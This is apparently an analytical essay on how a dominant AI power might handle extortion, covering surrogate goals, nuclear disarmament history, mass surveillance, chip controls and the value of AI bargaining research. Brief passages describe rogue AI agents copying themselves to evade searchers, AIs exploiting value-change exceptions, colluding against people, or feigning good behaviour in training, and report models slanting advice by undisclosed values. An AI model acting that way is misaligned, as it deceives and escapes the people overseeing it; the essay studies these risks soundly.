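A badly chosen surrogate could make extortion much more attractive. Suppose the dominant power's AI delegate treats a missile fired into empty ocean as if it had hit a city. The small country would lose 1,000 by carrying out a real attack, nearly all of it from retaliation, which is why its threat carried only a 5% chance of a launch. It might lose only 10 by firing into the ocean, so it could threaten to do so with certainty. The delegate would then pay almost 10,000 to prevent a launch into the ocean, when it would have paid at most 500 to avert a 5% chance of a real attack.

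Baumann replies that the surrogate should be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive than before. For example, the small country could deposit assets worth 50 with a third party that destroys them if the dominant power refuses. Its average loss would be the same as from a 5% chance of losing 1,000. If the delegate treats losing the deposit like a 5% chance of an attack and pays half the time, the small country gains 25 on average with either threat, while the dominant power's average loss falls from 300 to 50. A government that dreads a small chance of ruin would accept a larger deposit, so the right amount is partly a guess.

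A dominant power would also have to punish surrogate threats as severely as real ones. Death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres aren't, so some people who would never make a death threat might threaten to make the spheres. The power would also have to respond only to actors that could carry out the real threat, since anyone can carry out a surrogate one such as burning money. Weaker actors would therefore have the same incentive to acquire weapons as they would without the surrogate.

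Even then, no single surrogate would suit every extorter. Suppose one extorter would lose 800 by carrying out an attack and another would lose 200, while either would lose 500 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate. The first will switch to the surrogate and lose less than before if it carries out its threat, but the second will keep threatening cities. The target may not know which extorter it faces, which Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats as one of two key obstacles.

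The extorter has the opposite worry, that a target with less to fear will refuse more often. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the target should bargain exactly as it would if the extorter hadn't taken part. Under a stricter rule, the target would bargain as if it had known from the start that the extorter wouldn't take part. A dominant power following the stricter rule would have to keep buying interceptors and shelters as though it had no surrogate goal. Researchers haven't settled which rule is necessary.

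A power that can bind itself to a surrogate goal could perhaps bind itself to refuse instead, and lose nothing if that works. But refusal hurts extorters, and Baumann warns that they may punish it by attacking what the target really values. He suggests adopting the surrogate first, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate and does no real harm. A surrogate can also reduce the share of threats that refusal must prevent to be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 10 threats a year, refusing did less harm than yielding only if it prevented more than 80% of threats. If half of the extorters threatened the surrogate instead, that figure would fall to 60%.

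### Which extorters would switch

A state that bargains through AI delegates is the most promising case, because it usually wants the concession rather than the destruction. The state would still have to verify that the dominant power's delegate had really changed. Baumann suggests that an advanced AI could check by faithfully simulating the other side, but a small country can't simulate a system far more advanced than its own. It would also suspect a trick, because a target that only pretended to care about the deposit could let the small country threaten the deposit and then refuse to concede. Giving in once would be convincing, but it would also show others that threats work.

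If a poor country threatened to destroy its own savings unless it was given 100,000 chips, voters might also press their government to overrule its delegate and refuse. An uncontrolled AI wouldn't have this problem and could have a surrogate goal from the start.

A dominant coalition would have to coordinate its surrogates. If each member chose a different one, an extorter might prefer to threaten something real that they all valued, because that would put pressure on all of them at once.

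Extorters who only want money or computing time could switch to a less harmful threat fairly easily. A criminal gang or a rogue AI agent could threaten to publicly destroy cryptocurrency without revealing its own location. But a group that wants deaths or the publicity of a real attack gains from the attack itself, so no harmless substitute would appeal to it.

Physical weapons are also hard to redirect once they are in place. An extorter that has hidden a bomb in a city can threaten to burn money instead, but the bomb is still there, and it could go off by accident or the extorter could use it to back the next demand. If a timer will set it off unless the chips arrive, the extorter may no longer be able to switch threats. A stored pathogen poses a similar problem, since it can still leak or fall into the hands of someone who does want deaths.

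## Disarming and surveilling possible threateners instead of bargaining

A surrogate goal leaves the extorter with the bomb. A dominant power might prefer to take the bomb away before anyone threatens to use it, and then monitor everyone who could build another. If that worked, the power would never have to decide whether to give in to extortion. But it would be acting against many people and governments that had made no threat and might never make one.

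The United States had a chance to try this after 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its government proposed a negotiated version, and some prominent people argued for a violent one.

### The American nuclear monopoly

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations (text of the speech in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the supply of uranium, and would inspect and license all other nuclear activities.

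Baruch wanted an international authority to own dangerous atomic plants because inspection alone seemed too weak. A 1946 paper published by the State Department warned that any country producing atomic energy for industry would be close to being able to make a bomb. Advisers led by David Lilienthal had concluded that a ban policed only by inspectors offered no prospect of security, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*. If the authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant in other hands would be a clear warning.

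A country might still seize one of the authority's plants, and Baruch thought it could then make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted violations punished swiftly and insisted that no country be able to use its UN veto to protect a violator. The terms under discussion also recognised that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence, as Columbia Journalism School's *1946* records, so the negotiated version of disarmament was backed by the threat of war.

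Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to the authority while the Americans were still armed. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates who had applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

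This was a generous offer by the standards of a country with a monopoly, but it asked the weaker side to take the larger risk first. Baruch himself said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it", and a small nuclear state would surely say the same to a dominant AI power.

The violent alternative was to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, attributes similar reasoning to Winston Churchill. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war spread widely among American planners, although leaders were often cryptic about it because it meant striking first.

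*Historical Trends on Preemption* says the main reason the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union was probably moral aversion to starting a war. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. The Americans also doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb that August. In 1950, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* judged that American atomic forces could deliver a powerful blow but couldn't by themselves improve the American position in the Cold War.

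If moral aversion was the decisive reason, a democracy with a large lead in AI might show the same restraint. If doubt about the result was decisive, better AI could remove that doubt. An uncontrolled AI might have neither reason to hold back.

### Whether bombing a weapons programme delays it

Governments have tried preventive disarmament on a smaller scale by bombing nuclear facilities. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 such attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were.

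Only two of the attacks came in peacetime, both by Israel, against Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian plant in 2007. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains that both countries had concentrated their facilities in one place. The Osirak raid also made France unwilling to keep helping Iraq. Later programmes have been harder to hit because governments learned to spread out their sites and hide some of them. A dominant power with much better sensors might find more of the hidden sites.

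In the longer term, the Osirak raid may have had the opposite effect to the one Israel wanted. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that it triggered a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route, but ten years later it was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb. Saddam Hussein had agreed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The article cites the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for a successful operation that leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

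A strike can therefore both delay a bomb and make one more likely. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of seeking a bomb and would need five years to build it. A strike raises that chance to 80% but lengthens the work to ten years. The strike then cuts the chance that the country has a bomb from 10% to zero between the fifth and tenth years, but raises it from 10% to 80% after that.

That might have been a bad trade for Israel in 1981. A dominant AI power could benefit more from a delay if its lead were growing, since ten years might be enough to build defences that made the bomb nearly useless. But it would still have turned a country that probably wasn't a threat into a determined enemy, which might try to acquire a pathogen instead.

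Kreps and Fuhrmann found that strikes were most effective long before a threat was imminent, which is also when they are least legitimate under international law. This is a problem for a power that wants others to trust its promises. The Soufan Center (2025) similarly argued that the American strikes on Iran that year risked undermining the non-proliferation system the United States had helped to build.

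A weaker state cannot count on the fear of retaliation to protect it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps find that governments will accept serious consequences to attack a programme if they expect its owner to use the weapons or behave aggressively. A country that has made one extortion demand would fit that description well.

### Use, hide or automate

An actor that expects the dominant power to disarm it has reason to use its weapons, hide them or automate them first. Any of these could leave the dominant power worse off than if it had done nothing.

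A government that wants to survive has reason to use its weapons only if it expects to die anyway. It is more likely to make a demand first, like a small country whose missiles will soon be useless. A terrorist group with a pathogen has less reason to wait. If it had planned to keep the pathogen in reserve for years, expecting a raid next week would push it to release the pathogen now.

Small weapons are easier to hide than large ones. During a sixty-day ultimatum a country can disperse its warheads, but a group can move a few vials in an afternoon, and a rogue AI agent could copy itself to more computers as soon as it learned that someone was searching for it. A surprise attack would not warn the target, but it would also leave the target no chance to disarm peacefully.

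Automating the weapons, or letting junior officers fire them, makes accidents more likely. The superpowers took such risks during the Cold War. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the United States briefly kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and made an accidental or unauthorised attack more likely. He also cites Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, American officers several ranks down the chain of command had authority to launch nuclear weapons.

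Suppose a small country's arsenal carries a 0.1% yearly risk of accidental launch while it is locked up. When the country learns that the dominant power is preparing to disarm it, it authorizes its crews to fire, and the risk rises to 2% a year. If the preparations take three years, the chance of an accidental launch in that time is about 5.9%, the same as over about 60 years with the arsenal locked up. This comparison leaves out the danger that the country would have used its arsenal deliberately, for extortion or in a war, so disarmament could still be worthwhile, but the dominant power should count the accident risk that its preparations create.

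The same fear can affect countries trying to stop a dominant power from emerging. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rivals may sabotage an AI project or attack its datacentres while they still can.

### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" makes the best-known case for monitoring everyone, not just targeting particular arsenals. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

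For attacks by individuals and small groups, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point make mass destruction very easy.
2. Among billions of people, some would cause that destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Secrecy, deterrence, control of materials and attempts to change people's motives can't be relied on to stop all of them.
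4. Civilisation will therefore almost certainly suffer devastation unless governments can intercept nearly every attempt.
5. A single country that failed to do this could endanger all the others, so some authority must be able to make every country comply.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. The fourth step calls for what he terms preventive policing. The fifth calls for global governance, which would also have to restrain states if a new weapon gave a large advantage to whoever struck first.

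A dominant power could in theory supply both. Bostrom says that, for this argument, it would be enough if one superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He doesn't claim this would be desirable overall, and he treats the hypothesis itself as an open question.

Nick Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can call the wearer or send the police. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks governments would have to build the system in advance, because they might have only hours or days between the discovery of a dangerous technique and its first use.

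### How many attacks get through

Suppose that 1,000 people or groups in the world could carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of trying in a given year. Without any policing, and if every attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

a year. If policing stops 99% of attempts, the chance falls to about 1% a year. That is a huge improvement, but over 50 years it still adds up to about 39%. To keep the chance over 50 years below 1%, the police would have to stop about 99.98% of attempts.

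| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Practically certain |
| 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 99.98% | 0.02% | 1% |

As with a disarming strike, a single blind spot could make the real risk much higher than these figures.

Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to attack, would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how easy a future weapon will be to make. Cutting the 1,000 possible attackers to 500 would lower the yearly chance of an attack without policing from 63% to 39%. But if a new technology gave 100,000 people the same power, an attack would be practically certain even if that number were halved.

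The panopticon would also accuse innocent people. Even one false alarm per million people per year would mean about 8,000 a year in a world of 8 billion. With 1,000 possible attackers there would be about one real attempt a year, so nearly every alarm would be false. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate 80 times lower.

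Human reviewers could clear most of these people. If they released 99% of the innocent but also 1% of the plotters, wrongful detentions would fall to about 80 a year. But the share of attempts that get through would double to about 2%, and the chance of an attack over 50 years would rise from 39% to 63%. A government that had just lost a city would probably tell its reviewers to release fewer people.

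### Objections to watching everyone

The easiest premise to doubt is that such technologies exist. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. No civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own invention, though this is only weak evidence about weapons nobody has invented yet. The argument also requires that no affordable defence arrives in time, and filtered air and respirators might provide one against many pathogens.

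Bostrom says the case for these powers is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. On that view, someone who gives it a 5% chance should still take the argument seriously, but should demand much better safeguards and much smaller downsides.

A government could also turn the system on its opponents. Bostrom concedes that intense surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. If the chance of this were 0.5% a year and it were irreversible, the chance over 50 years would be about 22%. Most people would probably prefer that risk to near-certain devastation, but accepting it would be a terrible choice if the original danger was small.

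Keeping the cameras switched off until an emergency wouldn't remove this risk, because someone could seize the system and turn it on. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's operation, with each seeing only the information it needs. This could work fairly well within a democracy, but it is harder to arrange in a near-unipolar world, where few bodies may be independent of the dominant power. If that power is an uncontrolled AI, people would have to trust it to respect a safeguard it could probably bypass.

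Governments could reduce both abuse and error by watching fewer people. Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. If only a million people could use the dangerous equipment, monitoring them instead of everyone would cut false alarms from 8,000 a year to about one. These measures work only while the equipment is scarce.

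### Restricting chips and model weights

Advanced AI chips are scarce in this way, and many attacks may require AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat chips as they have treated uranium, by tracking them and stopping smugglers from selling them to rogue actors. Officials would monitor shipments, check that owners had scrapped obsolete chips, and require firmware that reports a chip's location.

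They also want companies to guard model weights against hackers and disloyal employees as closely as governments guard weapons designs. This would help only with models whose weights nobody has published yet.

The comparison with uranium becomes less reassuring over time. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of uranium or plutonium, and better engineering can't reduce that to a few grams, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If better algorithms triple what developers get from each unit of computing power every year, as in an earlier illustration, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. A rule that covered only clusters of more than 1,000 chips would soon miss it. The dominant power would have to track ever smaller groups of chips or use the delay the rule provides to build defences.

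*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares two ways of imposing such controls. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would by default cause human extinction. In the approach they favour, countries jointly build an "off switch" (the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere) and then use it. In the other, the United States races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide.

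They rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as low under both the American project and the joint halt. They rate the American project as high-risk for war, loss of control over the AI and a harmful regime becoming permanent, while the joint halt is low-risk for the first two and medium-risk for the third. These are the judgements of people who already favour a halt, but the comparison suggests that a dominant power's control might stop terrorists about as well as an agreement would, while creating more danger of other kinds. They also admit that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

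Restrictions can also create a motive for extortion. The small country in the running example threatens cities because it wants 100,000 chips it presumably can't buy. Baruch's plan tried to avoid a similar problem by promising every country licensed research and access to peaceful nuclear technology. A dominant power could likewise rent out computing time in datacentres it inspects. That might satisfy a country that wants economic growth, but not one that wants chips so it can stop depending on the dominant power.

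### What each policy costs

The table below takes the costs of paying and refusing, in billions of dollars, from the earlier example of 10 threats a year. The lower figure for refusing assumes that it deters 77% of extorters. At $140 a head, monitoring the world's population would cost about $1,120 billion. If monitoring stopped 99% of the threats and the power refused the rest, the threats carried out would add an average of $50 billion to that cost.

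| Policy | Yearly cost to the dominant power | Who else bears the burden | Effect on those who had threatened no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every demand | 1,000, or more if others copy the extorters | Other targets, who face bolder extorters | Some learn that threats pay |
| Refuse every demand | 1,150 to 5,000 | Victims of carried-out threats | Little |
| Deter with punishment | Depends on how easily the power can find extorters | People living near the extorter | Little, if the power punishes only extorters |
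| Monitor everyone | About 1,170 | Everyone, through lost privacy | About 8,000 false alarms a year |
| Disarm other states | The cost of inspections or strikes | The disarmed states | They lose their protection, or hide their weapons |

Monitoring costs about as much money as a fairly successful policy of refusal, but it would make attacks much rarer. With refusal alone, the power would still face about 2.3 threats a year, each with a 5% chance of being carried out, and would have only about a 3% chance of getting through 30 years without an attack. Adding monitoring would raise that chance to about 86%. This is a strong argument for monitoring if one attack would do irreparable harm. The argument is much weaker if the power could recover from an attack, because monitoring would then burden billions of people to prevent recoverable losses.

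These figures hold only if every threat comes from people the cameras can record. Tags around people's necks would not stop a rogue AI agent or a small country with its own missile force. The dominant power would have to send inspectors or launch strikes to disarm the country, and control computing hardware to stop the agent.

Paying, refusing and deterring are responses to actors who make threats or might be tempted to, but disarmament also takes weapons from governments that only want to be left alone. Some of these governments rely on their weapons for protection against a neighbour as well as the dominant power. The dominant power could promise to defend a country it had disarmed, but that country would then depend for its safety on the government that took its weapons.

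## Whether bargaining research matters if one power dominates

If a dominant power could disarm everyone able to threaten it, it would rarely have to bargain. That would make a small field of research on how AI systems negotiate, make commitments and respond to threats less relevant, because most of the field's examples involve two or more powerful systems that might fight each other.

Clifton raised the problem in his 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI. He calls a single dominant actor "prima facie preferable" to several powerful ones for avoiding conflict, at least once it has achieved dominance. But he doubts the analysis is that simple, and points to international relations research on which distributions of power are safest. He leaves open which distribution of AI power would be least risky, and whether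 anyone could steer towards it without fuelling an arms race.

Clifton counts extortion, like war, as a "cooperation failure", since carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too. He expects AI to change such disputes by giving the parties new ways to make binding commitments, to alter themselves or build successors, and to predict one another. People using powerful but narrow AI tools could also fail to cooperate, so the research applies as much to a dominant government as to a dominant AI system.

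Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on the "polarity problem", tentatively prefer a world with many powerful AIs. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If hundreds coexist, about a tenth will be friendly, and people may gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main danger of a world with many AIs is a long war between them in which people are collateral damage.

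This assumes that the friendly tenth could protect people from the rest, which isn't obvious. But if the argument is right, bargaining research could affect which outcome people should aim for, because making wars between AIs rarer would weaken the case for letting one of them win.

Researchers also have to choose their topics before they know which outcome will occur. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leading AI disempowers the second AI if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the second AI survives with a lag of 26 days but not 28. The model covers only AIs that could compete for dominance, so it leaves out a small state or terrorist group that could badly hurt the winner.

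### An argument from extortion

The case for bargaining research in a near-unipolar world rests on four premises:

1. Some weaker actor keeps the means to do catastrophic harm.
2. That actor would rather extort the dominant power than attack it or submit.
3. The dominant power would by default handle the threat badly.
4. Research done beforehand would improve how it does so.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 24% chance that all four are true. That might be enough to justify some research when cities are at stake, but the premises aren't equally strong.

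I think at least one weaker actor would very likely keep such weapons in the first years of dominance, but this is much less certain after a few decades. The best reason for doubt is that a dominant power could keep improving its defences until even nuclear arsenals were useless against it. However, it would have to neutralise every kind of threat. Suppose it has an independent 80% chance of neutralising each of five threats: missiles, smuggled warheads, pathogens, attacks on power grids, and its own AI agents turning on it. Its chance of neutralising all five is only about 33%.

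It is more doubtful that such an actor would choose extortion, since none of the governments that the United States confronted after 1991 got rich through extortion. A regime that wants to survive may prefer to trade or to keep its weapons for defence, and a group that wants mass death may attack without making demands. The remaining candidates for extortion are criminals, rogue AI agents with limited aims, and governments desperate for something the dominant power won't sell.

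However, the dominant power would face many of the same decisions in a standoff where nobody was extorting it. A small country that threatens to retaliate if anyone tries to disarm it may want only to be left alone, but the dominant power still has to decide whether to believe the threat and what to promise in return. If the premise covers these cases, it is much easier to accept. The most useful research would then be more about making promises that a frightened government could believe than about refusing demands.

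### Whether an aligned AI would still bargain badly

The three-post series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines when specialised work on conflict involving artificial general intelligence (AGI) is worth doing. It compares this work with work on intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

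Specialised bargaining research makes a difference only if capable AIs would sometimes fight even though both sides lose something by fighting. In addition, either intent alignment must not be enough to prevent those fights, or people must be able to make them less likely even if alignment fails. Otherwise, researchers might as well work on alignment and rely on the aligned systems to avoid conflict.

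A very capable AI might still fail to avoid a costly fight. Clifton and colleagues argue that AIs might be unable to share information and make binding promises, because early competition between several AIs could make it risky to adopt the tools for doing so, and because some commitments may be too hard to compute or verify.

Competitive pressure should be weaker for a dominant power, which can usually tolerate a few months' delay. Verification could be harder, because the stronger side's greater intelligence does not make its promises any easier for a small country to check.

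Their main worry about aligned systems is "unendorsed conflict", which results from decisions that none of the AIs' human principals would endorse after proper reflection. An AI could cause this while trying to follow its instructions. For example, a government might ask its AI to make the country immune to blackmail and get an irreversible refusal policy with the wrong default. Officials might have objected if they had understood the policy, but by the time they do, nobody can change it.

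The series also describes AIs that unintentionally corrupt their operators' preferences, and catastrophes that leave nobody able to correct an AI's misunderstanding. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example of a sensible safety rule that backfires. Developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and then a war kills everyone who could approve a change. The AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal, even if one would make the next threat harmless. An exception for surrogate goals when no human is available would have let the AI adopt one. Developers would have to define that exception very carefully, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons might try to use it.

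### A superintelligent system or a cautious government

One objection to bargaining research is that a superintelligent system wouldn't need people to teach it how to bargain. It could study every known approach, simulate its opponents and work out a better policy than today's researchers could. DiGiovanni partly agrees. He expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because the AIs or the people directing them might first make commitments that rule such improvements out.

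The reply is strongest if the system becomes superintelligent before it makes any binding commitments. But a government that gained a large lead might announce an absolute refusal policy as soon as its AI could enforce one, to commit before extorters did, and a more capable successor AI would inherit the policy. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. This evidence is anecdotal and models are improving quickly, but it is a reason not to let current models make permanent commitments.

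People might also keep the decision for themselves. A president who can reverse a bad policy is less likely to be trapped by it, although an extorter may be less likely to believe he will refuse the demand. Governments don't always choose such policies carefully. Nixon, for example, improvised his rule on hostages.

A president would probably also rely on AI advice, which could be biased. According to its abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' own values influence the information they give, and that the models often don't disclose this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when a user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI.

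An adviser that disliked giving in to threats could have a similar effect. If it put the chance of a launch in the running example at 0.5% instead of 5%, the most that seemed worth paying would fall from 500 to 50, and the president would refuse a demand for 100 that he should perhaps have paid. He would have made the decision himself, but based on an estimate he could not easily check.

If the dominant power is an uncontrolled AI, intent alignment has already failed. Clifton and colleagues suggest that developers might still influence how such an AI handles conflict by changing its early training to make spite or a fondness for risk less likely. Developers would have to do this before the AI starts behaving well merely to score well in training. This could prevent outcomes worse than extinction, but it gives researchers much less control than they would have over an aligned system.

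### Why do the research beforehand

Even if the dominant power would bargain badly by default, researchers might do better to wait. Future AI assistants could repeat years of today's theoretical work in days. The dominant power might also face catastrophic threats only briefly, until its defences are ready.

Suppose an extorter has a 5% chance each year of carrying out a catastrophic threat, and research lowers that to 4.5%. Over 20 years, this cuts the total risk from about 64% to 60%, or about four percentage points. If the danger lasts only two years, it cuts the total risk from 9.8% to 8.8%, or about one percentage point.

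But weaker actors have a reason to use their leverage before it disappears, so a short period could be unusually dangerous. If the yearly risk is 20% for two years, cutting that yearly risk by a tenth lowers the total risk from 36% to about 33%. The research is almost as valuable in that case as it would be over 20 years at the lower yearly risk.

Some questions can wait because better AI research assistants may become available. Working out which early commitments would be irreversible is more urgent, because an assistant can't help much once the government has made one. DiGiovanni's agenda divides the work roughly this way. He wants to test current models for commitments and reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, persuade AI companies to keep such improvements possible where that is easy, and prepare to delegate less urgent theory to AI.

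Research could also do harm. Better ways to make commitments would help a target bind itself to refuse, but they would also help an extorter bind itself to an attack. Clifton and colleagues warn that AIs better at cooperating might collude against people. DiGiovanni thinks that attempts to improve how models bargain could have large unintended effects, which is partly why he concentrates on narrow, unambiguous mistakes.

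The work is at least inexpensive. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its budget for the following year. If a launch would do $10,000 billion of harm, as in the running example, research costing $400,000 would pay for itself by lowering the chance of a launch by one in 25 million. But the same calculation would justify almost any safety research, so it is more useful to compare this work with what the same people could achieve in alignment or pathogen defence, which would also help against attackers who never make a demand.

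### Which research would carry over

Some bargaining research would be useful whatever the balance of power, but some of it is mainly about parties that are roughly equal.

| Research topic | Value to a dominant power facing threats |
|---|---|
| Responding to threats | High, including how to tell extortion from deterrence |
| Making commitments verifiable | High, if a much weaker party can check them |
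| Giving assurances | Higher than between equals, because strength makes promises harder to believe |
| Preventing incompatible commitments | High while extorters and targets can still race to commit |
| Preventing spite in AI systems | High on both sides of a threat |
| Fair division between equals | Low, except within a dominant coalition |

*A rough judgement of how well each topic transfers.*

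Fair division transfers badly because the standard solutions can reward whoever makes the worst threat. The best known, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the deal that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Suppose that without a deal the small country is certain to launch, which would cost the dominant power 10,000 and the small country 1,000. If money is worth the same to both, the solution is the payment x that maximises

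(10,000 − x)(1,000 + x)

which is 4,500, or 45 times what the small country asked for. If no deal means only a 5% chance of a launch, the payment falls to 225. If it means that both sides leave each other alone, the payment is zero. The formula can't settle which of these is the right default, and that is most of what the two governments disagree about.

A dominant coalition could still use methods from bargaining research to share the cost of its defences or to compensate a member whose cities were most exposed. In theory, its members would have more reason to accept a formula because none of them would be threatening the others.

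Safe Pareto improvements apply better to a world with one dominant power. DiGiovanni points out that, unlike Nash's solution, they don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. The small country and the dominant power could both prefer a harmless substitute for a launch even if they disagree completely about who deserves the chips.

The Center's current priorities fit the near-unipolar case fairly well, although the Center didn't choose them for it. In *About us*, it describes its focus as harmful propensities in AI systems and cooperation failures between them. On its research page, it lists two main agendas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on the "personas" that language models acquire in training, and says that Clifton's 2020 agenda remains influential. It plans to continue the work on safe Pareto improvements in 2027.

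The persona research is relevant because an AI that enjoys hurting its opponent would have less reason to drop a threat after its target refuses. In 2025 the Center studied whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings, but it hasn't published the results. A small country that trained its military AI on such games might unintentionally make it spiteful.

The theory may need more adaptation. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that can make binding commitments before they negotiate. Each agent can also refuse to learn what the other has committed to, which may discourage the other from making commitments meant to influence it. A dominant power could try this by having its negotiators ignore all messages until its refusal policy was in place. But an extorter that had already bound itself to launch at the end of the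 month unless paid would still launch, and the dominant power would have missed its chance to pay.

DiGiovanni leaves out private information, reputation and the choices of the AIs' developers to keep the model simple. He doubts that private information would change which remedies look most promising. Reputation is harder to leave out when one rich target faces many possible extorters, since much of the harm from paying the first comes from the others finding out. Many of those extorters would be people with no advanced AI, who couldn't read the dominant power's commitments or make their own readable. A version of the model for this case would need one strong target, many weaker actors watching it, and promises simple enough for the weakest of them to check.
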